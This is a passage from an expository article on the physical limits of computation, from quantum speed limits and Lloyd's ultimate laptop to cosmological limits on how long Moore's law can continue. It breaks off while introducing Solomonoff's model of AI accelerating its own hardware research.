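The limits on silicon don't apply to other materials, and reversible logic could in principle avoid the Landauer limit. The next two limits apply to every machine. A machine contains a finite amount of energy, which limits how often it can change its state and so how fast it can compute. Because it also occupies a finite space, it has a finite number of possible states, which limits its memory.

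### How energy limits speed

A computer needs distinguishable states. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin (1998) worked out the shortest time in which a system with a given energy can change from one state to an orthogonal one.

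A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns (energy ÷ h) times per second, where h is Planck's constant. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting state when the hands, weighted by the size of their parts, cancel out. The quickest way to get there uses two equal parts, one with no energy and one with energy 2E, so that the average is E. One hand stands still while the other makes 2E/h turns per second, and after half a turn they point in opposite directions. That takes a time of h/4E, so

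changes per second ≤ 4E ÷ h = 2E ÷ πħ

where ħ is h ÷ 2π. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound in the form that Lloyd uses. E is the average energy above the lowest energy the system can have.

No other combination of energies is faster. The proof uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x ≥ 0. We apply it to the angle x that each hand has turned and take the weighted sum over all the hands. When the hands cancel out, the weighted sums of the cosines and sines are both zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so the time t must be at least h/4E.

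One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10^33 changes per second if the system switches between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can change at most half as fast, about 3 × 10^33 times per second. The energy in the formula is the energy the machine contains, not the energy it uses up, and a reversible computer could in principle keep reusing the same joule.

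Simple quantum computers already run at this limit. Some store a bit in the magnetic direction of an atomic nucleus, and a magnetic field flips it in exactly the minimum time for the energy involved. They are slow only because that energy is tiny. Nearly all of an ordinary computer's energy is in the form of mass.

Mandelstam and Tamm published an older bound in 1945 that has the same form but uses the spread of the energies instead of their average. A system with little energy on average can still have a wide spread, so the older bound did not rule out very fast computing with very little energy. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), physicists then assumed without much justification that the longer of the two minimum times was the true one. Levitin and Toffoli proved in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that this combined bound cannot be improved.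 Only the state with two equal parts reaches it exactly, but other states can come arbitrarily close.

### Bremermann's limit and parallel machines

Hans Bremermann proposed a limit of this kind in 1962 by combining Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel with the uncertainty relation between energy and time. People usually quote it as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. That is a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin bound for the same mass.

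Bremermann's limit concerns how many bits a signal can carry per second, while Margolus and Levitin counted changes of state. Critics also objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, consider him partly vindicated because others have since derived a limit proportional to energy more soundly. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) gives one such derivation. It divides the most information a region can hold by the time light takes to cross the region. The region's size cancels out, leaving about 4 × 10^51 bits per second for one kilogram. This is 28 times Bremermann's figure, a difference of fewer than five doublings.

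Running many processors in parallel does not raise the speed limit set by the total energy. If N logic gates share the energy E equally, each can perform at most 2E/(πħN) operations per second. Together they can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, the same as one gate with all the energy. A parallel design can still suit a particular calculation better.

### How entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Physicists had been counting such states since the nineteenth century, because a system's entropy is

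S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives the number of bits. To find the largest possible memory of a machine, one can therefore calculate the highest entropy that its energy and volume allow. The machine itself does not have to be in a disordered state. While it computes, it is in one definite state, and the maximum entropy measures how many others it could have been in.

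Jacob Bekenstein found a general upper limit by thinking about black holes. A black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its surface. When an object falls in, its entropy disappears from the outside world, and the black hole's surface grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object had more entropy than the surface gained, total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So the object's entropy must have a limit, and for a sphere of radius R that contains energy E it is

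bits ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. This is the Bekenstein bound.

Physicists still discuss what the Bekenstein bound limits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested it on messages to an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits (qubits) stayed within the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker kind of quantum message that lets the receiver check a guess about a state but not recover the state, could exceed it unless both sender and receiver were restricted. This exception does not affect ordinary computer memory.

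### A one-kilogram, one-litre computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. If all of that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd estimated the memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer by assuming that all its mass had turned into radiation that filled the litre evenly. The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or about 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd counted only light and left out other particles that would appear at such temperatures, but this matters little because even ten thousand times as many kinds of particles would increase the memory only tenfold.

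The Bekenstein bound is far looser. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, it is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, or 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. To reach it, a machine would have to store each bit with as little energy as possible. Margolus (2021), in *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics*, explains that a bit takes the least energy when it is stored in a wave as wide as the whole region. Only a few different waves of that size fit into a litre, and all others must be shorter and take more energy. Lloyd's estimate, which is based on radiation, is therefore the more realistic guide to what a litre could hold.

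Each bit in this machine could flip about 10^10 times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. The machine would therefore suit work that splits into nearly independent parts, but would be much slower when every step depends on a distant result.

Nobody knows how to control matter under such conditions. Lloyd's nearest real example is a collision between two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator, which lasts long enough for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. Physicists can choose how the nuclei collide but cannot make them run a useful program.

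### One bit per atom

Lloyd also described a less extreme machine made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains on the order of 10^25 atoms, and experimental quantum computers already store bits in single atoms. If every atom held one bit, the machine would store on the order of 10^25 bits, about a millionth of the ultimate laptop's memory.

Ordinary electrical forces between the atoms could flip each bit about 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. The Margolus–Levitin bound implies that this rate requires about one electronvolt per atom, a typical energy for a chemical bond. In one second, such a machine would perform as many operations as Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the computers on Earth could perform in a year.

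The memory is more attainable than the computing speed. A kilogram of DNA could in principle hold 3.6 × 10^24 bits, about a third of Lloyd's round figure of 10^25. Getting the data in and out would be harder. Reading 10^25 bits once at the memory bandwidth of an H100 would take about 12,000 years, so a useful machine would need an enormous number of parallel connections.

### Compression to a black hole

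A smaller computer is better suited to step-by-step calculations because signals travel shorter distances. But a computer cannot be compressed indefinitely, since a kilogram of matter squeezed to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres becomes a black hole.

If the one-litre computer were compressed into a black hole, its speed limit would stay at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, because that limit depends only on energy, which would not change. Its memory would fall to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about as much as 60,000 H100s hold. A black hole, unlike radiation in a litre, stores exactly as much as the Bekenstein bound allows. The bound is proportional to the radius, so shrinking the radius by a factor of 4 × 10^25 lowers the bound from 1.6 × 10^42 bits to 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

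With so few bits sharing all the energy, each could flip in about the time a signal takes to travel around the black hole, so the calculation would be entirely serial.

A black hole computer may be impossible to program. Lloyd's idea depends on the theory that black holes do not destroy information but release it in altered form as they evaporate. Someone would encode the input in the matter that forms the black hole and read the answer from the radiation it emits. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations.

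### From distances to years

Lloyd assumed that a laptop in 2000 had about 10^10 bits of memory and performed 10^10 operations per second. The ultimate laptop is 40 orders of magnitude faster but has only 21 orders of magnitude more memory. At one doubling every two years, laptops would reach its speed in 266 years and its memory in about 140.

Memory might still take longer, because it no longer doubles every two years. The same 70 doublings would take about 250 years at the 3.6-year doubling time of recent AI chips, and more than 350 years at the pace of single DRAM chips.

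A machine with one bit per atom is 30 orders of magnitude faster than the laptop and has 15 orders of magnitude more memory. At two years per doubling, the speed would take 200 years to reach and the memory 100. Lloyd thought that memory might reach atomic density within 50 years, but he meant bits per unit of area, which had grown by a factor of 10^8 in the previous 50 years and needed to grow by that factor again. Filling the whole kilogram would also require stacking such layers throughout its volume.

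In Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), Levitin gave a much shorter estimate of 75 to 80 years for computers to reach the quantum limit. He and Toffoli had calculated that a perfect quantum computer would perform 10^16 times as many operations per second as the fastest processors of 2009 with the same energy. A gain that large takes 53 doublings, or 80 years if each takes 18 months and 106 years if each takes two years.

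The article gives no derivation of the factor of 10^16, but a rough calculation gives about the same number. A processor that drew 100 watts and ran at 3 gigahertz used about 3 × 10^-8 joules per clock cycle. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, that energy would allow 2 × 10^26 operations per second, about 10^16 times the 10^10 or so that such a processor performed.

Levitin and Toffoli asked how fast a computer could run on the energy it already handles. Lloyd asked how fast it could run if its whole mass became usable energy, an assumption that raises the speed limit by 24 orders of magnitude.

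| Estimate | Starting point | Gap to the limit | Doubling time | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lloyd, speed | laptop of 2000, 10^10 operations/s | 10^40 | 2 years | 266, rounded to 250 |
| Lloyd's laptop, memory | laptop of 2000, 10^10 bits | 10^21 | 2 years | 140 |
| Levitin and Toffoli | fastest processors of 2009, per unit of energy | 10^16 | about 18 months | 75–80 |

All three calculations assume that steady doubling continues until the limit is reached. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Physics Today that Moore's law would probably not last more than another 20 years. Kumar expected devices to reach their own, much nearer limits by 2045 to 2055, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 2045 for silicon.

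### Errors and heat

Markov distinguishes tight limits, which engineers can nearly reach, from loose ones. The quantum limits are extremely loose, because a machine would overheat long before it reached them.

Every computer makes errors, and correcting them erases information, which produces heat that has to leave through the machine's surface. Lloyd calculated that radiation at 590 million kelvin could carry away about 7 × 10^42 bits per second from each square metre, or 7 × 10^40 from the ultimate laptop's surface of a hundredth of a square metre. Because the laptop performs more than 10^50 operations per second, it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations.

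Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through the machine, slightly more than the Sun emits. It would take in and give off energy equivalent to its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. The radiation pressure on the container would be about a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run well below its maximum speed.

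The machine with one bit per atom has the same problem at lower temperatures. If each of its 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, it would release 3 × 10^19 watts, or about 170 times the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. A one-litre cube that shed heat as fast per square centimetre as an H100 could shed only about 52 kilowatts, enough to erase 1.8 × 10^25 bits per second at the Landauer limit. The machine could reach full speed only if it erased no more than one bit in about 560 trillion operations, including bits erased in error correction.

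The table compares one-litre machines. The first row counts operations on 16-bit numbers, and the others count changes to single bits.

| One-litre machine | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Silicon at Ho and colleagues' limit, 52 kW of cooling | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| One bit erased per operation at the Landauer limit, 52 kW of cooling | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| One bit per atom, almost no erasing | 10^40 |
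| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 |

Without reversible computing, two-year doublings starting from Lloyd's laptop of 2000 could therefore have continued for about 100 years instead of 266. Removing heat ten times as fast would add less than seven years.

### Whether energy alone sets the speed limit

Physicists have since found many related speed limits. *A Unifying Quantum Speed Limit For Time-Independent Hamiltonian Evolution* (Chau and Zeng, 2023) combines several of them into one formula. Shanahan and colleagues (2017) found in *Quantum Speed Limits Across the Quantum-to-Classical Transition* that classical systems have speed limits too, contrary to what most physicists had believed. Margolus showed that any reasonable measure of a system's range of energies leads to nearly the same maximum number of distinct states. These refinements hardly affect a figure like 10^50.

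A more serious dispute is over what counts as an operation. Lloyd assumed that each one takes the machine to a state distinguishable from the previous one. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer for which this is not true.

Jordan's machine includes a step counter, which starts in a combination of many values at once. The machine's program consists of G idle steps, the G operations of the calculation, and G more idle steps. The machine begins spread out over the first idle steps, moves through the calculation as a wave, and ends spread out over the last idle steps with the answer complete. The wave is as wide as the calculation is long, so the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is. The number of operations per second for a given energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. In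 a worked example with more idle steps, the machine completes the calculation with a probability of at least 88%.

This design disproves the idea that energy alone limits computing speed, but Jordan doubts that unlimited speed is possible. If the forces between the machine's parts have a fixed strength, the design saves energy without making the computer faster. Nobody knows whether it could work with noise. Jordan suggests that deriving a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can pack its qubits and how fast signals travel between them.

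Margolus replied that a fast computer must have small parts close together, and that confining a signal to a small space takes momentum and therefore energy. Spreading the signal out along its path, as in Jordan's design, leaves it just as confined in the other directions, so Margolus thinks each step still needs a minimum amount of energy. This is a short physical argument, not a full proof. It relies on the kind of extra assumption that Jordan asked for, so the two disagree less than they first appear to.

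In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) raised a different objection, that a single qubit can solve a certain problem faster than the limit allows for hardware that stores every bit in distinguishable states. Quantum computers can sometimes solve a problem in fewer steps, so a limit on steps per second does not directly limit how quickly they can solve problems.

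A useful computer has to do more than pass through distinct states, so it may not be able to reach the maximum rate. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) derives different speed limits for machines with classical control and machines with quantum control, and proves that quantum control can reach the faster rate for any computation.

Jordan's own suggestion gives an estimate of how much the dispute matters. In a litre with 10^25 evenly spaced bits, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, and light covers that distance in 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. If every operation involves two neighbouring bits and takes at least that long, the machine can perform at most about 3 × 10^42 operations per second. That is about 300 times Lloyd's figure for one bit per atom, and would allow 17 more years of growth if computing power doubles every two years. For the ultimate laptop, with its much denser memory,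 the same calculation gives a result within a factor of two of Lloyd's limit.

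## Limits from the expansion of the universe

The quantum limits apply to each kilogram of matter, so a civilisation that had reached them could still compute more by using more matter. It would soon have to get that matter from outside the solar system, and nothing it sends out can travel faster than light.

### Cubic growth

Machines that spread out from Earth at the speed of light fill a sphere, and in uniform space the matter inside grows with the cube of the elapsed time t. At any moment its growth rate is

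3 ÷ t per year

After 100 years of expansion, the sphere's volume grows by 3% a year. After 1,000 years it grows by 0.3% a year, so the next doubling takes about 260 years. Computing power that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year. The sphere's growth rate drops below that in less than nine years, when the machines have passed only a handful of stars, and below 2% after about 150 years. In the real galaxy, the number of stars within reach grows even more slowly, because most of them lie in a disc about a thousand light-years thick. Once the sphere is wider than the disc's thickness, the number of stars inside it grows roughly with the square of the time.

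The same argument applies to economic growth. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. If the economy doubled every year, its growth could continue for at most about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, for at most 20 years.

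Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) collects similar estimates. The physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, meeting demand would require solar panels on all of Earth's land in less than 350 years, the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy in 2,500 years. Growth would have to end well before then, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson expects growth to speed up first, until the economy doubles every week or two. In that case, growth would reach its limits within a century or two.

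Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses some readers' objection that people might keep making life better without using more material. Even if the objection is right about economic value, it doesn't apply to computing, which always needs matter and energy.

### The cosmic event horizon

Even cubic growth comes to an end, because space is expanding. A distant galaxy moves away from us at speed H × d, where d is its distance and H is the expansion rate of the universe. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. Physicists call the cause dark energy, and in the simplest theory it is a constant energy density of empty space. In that case, dark energy dominates as matter thins out, H approaches a fixed value, and large distances grow in proportion to e^(Ht).

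Galaxies at a distance of c/H recede from us at the speed of light. If a galaxy beyond that distance sends a signal towards us now, the space between us and the signal grows faster than the signal can cross it, so the signal never arrives. This distance is called the cosmic event horizon, and *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) puts it at about 18 billion light-years. Nothing we send out today can reach a galaxy beyond it either.

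Galaxies fade gradually as the expansion carries them towards the horizon. The wavelength of the light we receive from outside our local supercluster of galaxies stretches by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from those galaxies will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so no instrument could detect them.

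The amount of matter a civilisation can reach therefore depends on how fast it travels. The figures below come from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). Distances are given as they are today.

| Expansion | Farthest matter reached | Total mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one supercluster | 330 million light-years | 3.3 × 10^47 kg |
| At 50% of light speed | 4 billion light-years | 6.3 × 10^50 kg |
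| At 80% of light speed | 7.6 billion light-years | 4.2 × 10^51 kg |
| At 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion light-years | 2.3 × 10^52 kg |

About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which might supply energy but probably cannot store or process information. Even with dark matter included, the mass in the last row is only 73 doublings above the mass of the solar system. At one doubling every two years, a civilisation already using the solar system's entire mass would need that much 147 years later, but collecting it would take billions of years.

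### The most that one civilisation could compute

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman used the horizon to calculate how much information a civilisation could process in the whole future of the universe. They imagined self-replicating machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they find into radiation, for instance by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the energy home. Sending the matter itself would be worse, because the expansion slows moving matter relative to its surroundings, so it would need repeated pushes to get home.

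The machines have to travel out, and the radiation has to travel back, before the expansion separates them from home for good. This is possible only for matter that is now less than half the horizon distance away, a region that makes up one eighth of the volume inside the horizon.

The returning radiation also loses energy as its wavelength stretches. If x is the distance of the matter today as a fraction of the horizon distance, the share of the energy that arrives is

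(1 − 2x) ÷ (1 − x)

The share of energy that reaches home falls from 89% at a tenth of the horizon distance to 67% at a quarter and zero at half. Only matter within half the horizon distance, an eighth of the total, can therefore contribute. Krauss and Starkman put the average loss from this matter at a factor of eight, which leaves 1/64 of the energy of all matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. That seems too low, because averaging their own formula over the volume gives a loss of less than a factor of three, so about 1/22 of the energy would arrive. The difference is only about one and a half doublings, which hardly matters here.

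The energy needed to process a bit depends on temperature. The event horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, as the horizon of a black hole does, at a temperature of

ħH ÷ 2πk

or about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer can get colder than this only by spending energy on refrigeration. At this temperature Landauer's limit is about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit, and dividing the collected energy by it gives

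1.35 × 10^120 bits

Krauss and Starkman also considered a network of computers that use matter where they find it and send home only their results. This avoids the energy lost on the way, but each computer has only a limited time before its results can no longer reach home. That time is

(1/H) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

or about 31 billion years at a tenth of the horizon distance, 15 billion at a quarter and none at half. Adding up the operations that the Margolus–Levitin bound allows in that time, they found that the network could process about a sixth as much as a central computer, which has unlimited time to use its energy.

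A civilisation can erase at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits. A reversible computer could perform more steps than that, but it would still have to erase bits to correct errors and, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, to create blank memory.

### The 600-year limit on Moore's law

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. They did not show how they converted bits to years, but the number is easy to reproduce. The base-2 logarithm of 1.35 × 10^120 is 399, and 399 doublings of 18 months take 599 years. The calculation apparently starts from a single bit.

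Krauss later lowered the figure to less than 400 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes at least part of the difference to the century or more of doubling that has already happened.

For a date counted from now, suppose that the world's AI chips amount to about 55 million H100s at the end of 2026, that they run at peak speed, and that each 16-bit operation processes about 1,000 bits. They then process R = 1.7 × 10^33 bits a year. If this rate doubles every T years, the total reaches a limit N after

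T × log₂(N × ln 2 ÷ (R × T)) years

The limit applies to the total, but with steady doubling the total soon grows as fast as the yearly rate. The figure of 1,000 bits per operation is a guess, but lowering it to one bit would add only ten doublings.

The formula still assumes that all the energy is available as soon as it is needed, and that computers can run at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Neither would be true within 600 years. Machines that left today would have travelled at most 600 light-years, and the radiation left over from the Big Bang would keep space at 2.7 kelvin. The last column of the table corrects for both. It counts only matter that light could have reached by then, at the density near the Sun (about three solar masses in a cube ten light-years wide). It also assumes that computers turn all of this matter into energy and release their heat at 2.7 kelvin.

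| Doubling time | From a single bit | From late 2026, all collectable energy | From late 2026, matter within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 798 years | 574 years | 276 years |
| 18 months | 599 years | 431 years | 206 years |
| 7 months (3.3× a year) | 232 years | 168 years | 78 years |

Starting from today's computing capacity shortens the 600 years to about 430 at the same doubling time, and to less than 170 at the recent growth rate of AI chip capacity. Counting only reachable matter cuts the time by about another half. Even the shortest figure assumes that matter is converted perfectly into energy, that machines travel at light speed and that results never have to be sent back.

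Practical limits come much sooner. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* reported that, when Krauss and Starkman's paper appeared, people in the semiconductor industry expected Moore's law to break down within a decade or two.

### What the universe has computed so far

In 2002 Lloyd asked how much computing could already have taken place. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, he treated all matter within the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang as one computer. The Margolus–Levitin bound gives the number of operations per second for that much energy, and multiplying by the age of the universe t gives roughly

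(t ÷ Planck time)²

where the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, is the scale at which gravity and quantum mechanics become equally important. The result is about 10^120 operations. Converting all the matter into radiation, as in Lloyd's one-litre computer, would give the largest memory, about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the maximum rises to about 10^120 bits, but nobody has the complete theory of quantum gravity needed to confirm this.

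No computer built since the Big Bang can have performed more operations than the number above, and a quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate the whole history of the universe. For comparison, Lloyd generously estimated that all human-made computers had performed 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote, on about 10^21 bits.

Lloyd's number of operations is close to Krauss and Starkman's number of bits, although his describes the past and theirs the future, because the two formulas have nearly the same form. Apart from a numerical factor, Krauss and Starkman's limit is (1/H ÷ Planck time)². Lloyd's formula uses the universe's present age in place of 1/H, and the two happen to be close. But most of Lloyd's operations are particles moving about and colliding, while Krauss and Starkman count bits that a civilisation could process deliberately.

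Even for Lloyd's universe-sized computer, the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, not exponentially. Each doubling therefore requires the universe to become 41% older.

### If dark energy is changing

Krauss and Starkman assumed that dark energy is constant, but astronomers now have some evidence against that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. In March 2025 its team reported from three years of data that the expansion is still accelerating, but that dark energy seems to be getting weaker. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced by the result, but that the cosmologist George Efstathiou is not.

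The strength of the evidence against constant dark energy, expressed in standard deviations, or sigmas, depends on which measurements astronomers combine. A 3-sigma result would appear by chance about once in 370 cases, and physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery. DESI's data and measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang together disagree with constant dark energy at 3.1 sigma, according to *Evidence for evolving dark energy* (2025).

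Adding exploding stars, which also serve as distance markers, at first strengthened the case for changing dark energy. After the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its set of these stars, the evidence with that set fell to 3.2 sigma. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five descriptions of how dark energy might change with three sets of exploding stars and got results between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports that two of the three sets now give less than 3 sigma. The preference for changing dark energy appears only when researchers combine several kinds of distance measurement, as *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) notes, so an error in one of them could be responsible.

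Other recent results still suggest that dark energy changes over time. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a new catalogue of exploding stars that supports this. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). A team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further in 2025, suggesting that the expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) disputes this. Constant dark energy is in some doubt, but nobody has ruled it out.

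A weaker dark energy might not remove the horizon. In their earlier paper, Krauss and Starkman showed that the expansion keeps accelerating, and reachable energy stays finite, as long as the dominant energy density falls by less than a factor of four each time distances in the universe double, compared with a factor of eight for ordinary matter.

If dark energy weakened and then stayed constant, the final expansion rate could be half of what Krauss and Starkman assumed. The horizon would then be twice as far away and enclose about eight times as much matter, and the lowest temperature would be half as high. By their formula, a civilisation could process about 16 times as many bits, which is four more doublings, or six more years of growth if each doubling takes 18 months.

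If dark energy instead gets stronger over time, the limit is much lower, because the horizon moves closer and gets hotter. A civilisation would then do better by computing early and in many places. In one such case, Krauss and Starkman found that a network could process up to 10^10 times as much as a central computer.

The expansion could also reverse and end in a collapse, sometimes called the Big Crunch. Matter would get hotter and denser, so it could compute faster as the end approached. According to Lloyd, the total amount of computation would still be finite unless the energy in a given region rose at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the time left before the end. He thought quantum gravity made an infinite total unlikely.

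### Dyson's argument for endless computation

If dark energy faded completely, there might be no horizon and no lowest temperature. The physicist Freeman Dyson considered such a universe in 1979, before anyone knew that the expansion was accelerating. He argued that life in it could continue forever on a finite supply of energy, although its pulse would "beat more slowly" (quoted in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*).

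Dyson assumed that a living or thinking system could run at any temperature T, with the speed of all its processes proportional to T. Each thought would then take energy proportional to T, so the system's power use would be proportional to T². By cooling as the universe cools, the system could have more and more thoughts per joule.

Getting rid of heat is harder, because the power a system can radiate falls at least as fast as T³ as its temperature T drops. Below some temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. Dyson's solution was for the system to hibernate, staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T and continuing to radiate while asleep. On average, it then thinks at a rate proportional to T² and uses power proportional to T³.

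If the temperature falls as t^(−0.4), the average rate of thought falls as t^(−0.8), and the total number of thoughts grows without limit, as t^0.2. Power falls as t^(−1.2), fast enough to keep the total energy finite. The number of thoughts is also unlimited and the total energy finite if the temperature falls as t^(−a), for any a greater than 1/3 and no greater than 1/2.

Computing would then never end, but the total number of thoughts would grow far more slowly than exponentially. With the exponent in the example, each doubling of the total takes 31 times as long as all the time before it. If the first trillion years produced a certain number of thoughts, producing that many again would take another 31 trillion years.

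Dyson's plan fails if dark energy is constant. Once the system has cooled to the temperature of the horizon, it cannot cool any further, so every later thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that the plan fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman thought hibernation would fail in any expanding universe. A hibernating system needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. The system would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it would only ever receive a finite number of particles of background radiation. Their most general objection is that a finite system has a finite number of states, so it could compute forever only by repeating itself.

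Dyson replied that his argument still works for analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of separate bits. But the Bekenstein bound limits the number of states of any system with a given size and energy, digital or analog. The bound rises with size, so a system with a fixed amount of energy might avoid repetition by growing for ever. Nobody has shown how to build one that would keep working as it became more diffuse.

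### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation could get near Krauss and Starkman's total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits only by saving its energy until the universe had cooled. At today's 2.7 kelvin, the same 3.5 × 10^67 joules would be enough for only about 10^90 bits.

Sandberg and colleagues used this difference to suggest why we see no aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Advanced civilisations may have collected their resources and gone dormant. The background radiation will cool to the temperature of the horizon in about 1.4 trillion years, and by then a joule will erase 10^30 times as many bits as it does today. With that gain, the mass of the Earth would power more computing than all the mass in the observable universe could now.

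A real civilisation would gain less, because its own waste heat would keep it warm. Even if it spread out over a whole supercluster and used only one watt, it would stay at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin. It could erase more bits with the same energy by working more slowly, but it might run out of time, because some theories predict that protons decay after about 10^33 years or more. A civilisation that used up a supercluster's ordinary matter before its protons decayed would erase about 10^80 bits. One that ran at 10^-8 kelvin would erase about 10^93, but would take far longer.

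In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) rejected Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning. Under Landauer's limit, the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of whatever absorbs the disorder. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that this must be the background radiation, but the universe is full of objects that are not in equilibrium with one another and can also absorb disorder.

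Suppose that a civilisation owns a hot body and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cold body, until both have the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their entropy once their temperatures are equal. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula. A civilisation can therefore erase these bits now or in a trillion years and get the same number, so it gains nothing by waiting.

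Releasing heat into a large black hole is another way to avoid the wait. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that large black holes are already far colder than the background. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, so using it this way would provide a gain of more than 10^16 today.

Waiting does help once a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. The only temperature difference left is then between that matter and the cooling background, and the number of bits the civilisation can still erase rises roughly as 1/T, where T is the background temperature. If it used that difference a little at a time while the background cooled, it would lose nearly all of the gain. Bennett and colleagues derived this from a simple model that leaves out most effects of the expansion, and they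 do not know whether waiting would still help, even in this case, in a realistic model.

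## What happens if AI speeds up its own hardware and software

The time-left formula assumes a constant doubling time. That was reasonable while people did all the research, because faster computers did not make people think much faster. If AI does the research, faster computers speed it up, so each doubling can take less time than the last.

### Computers that design faster computers

In 1985 the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. With as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, progress would go twice as fast and the doubling time would drop to two years. Each dollar would then buy more artificial scientists, who would speed up progress further. He wrote this as two equations:

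dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial, divided by the number of human ones, and x is the computing power a dollar buys relative to its starting level. R is yearly spending divided by what it would cost at the start to match the whole human field with machines. The constant 0.173 is ln 2 ÷ 4, which gives the old four-year doubling time when c is 1.

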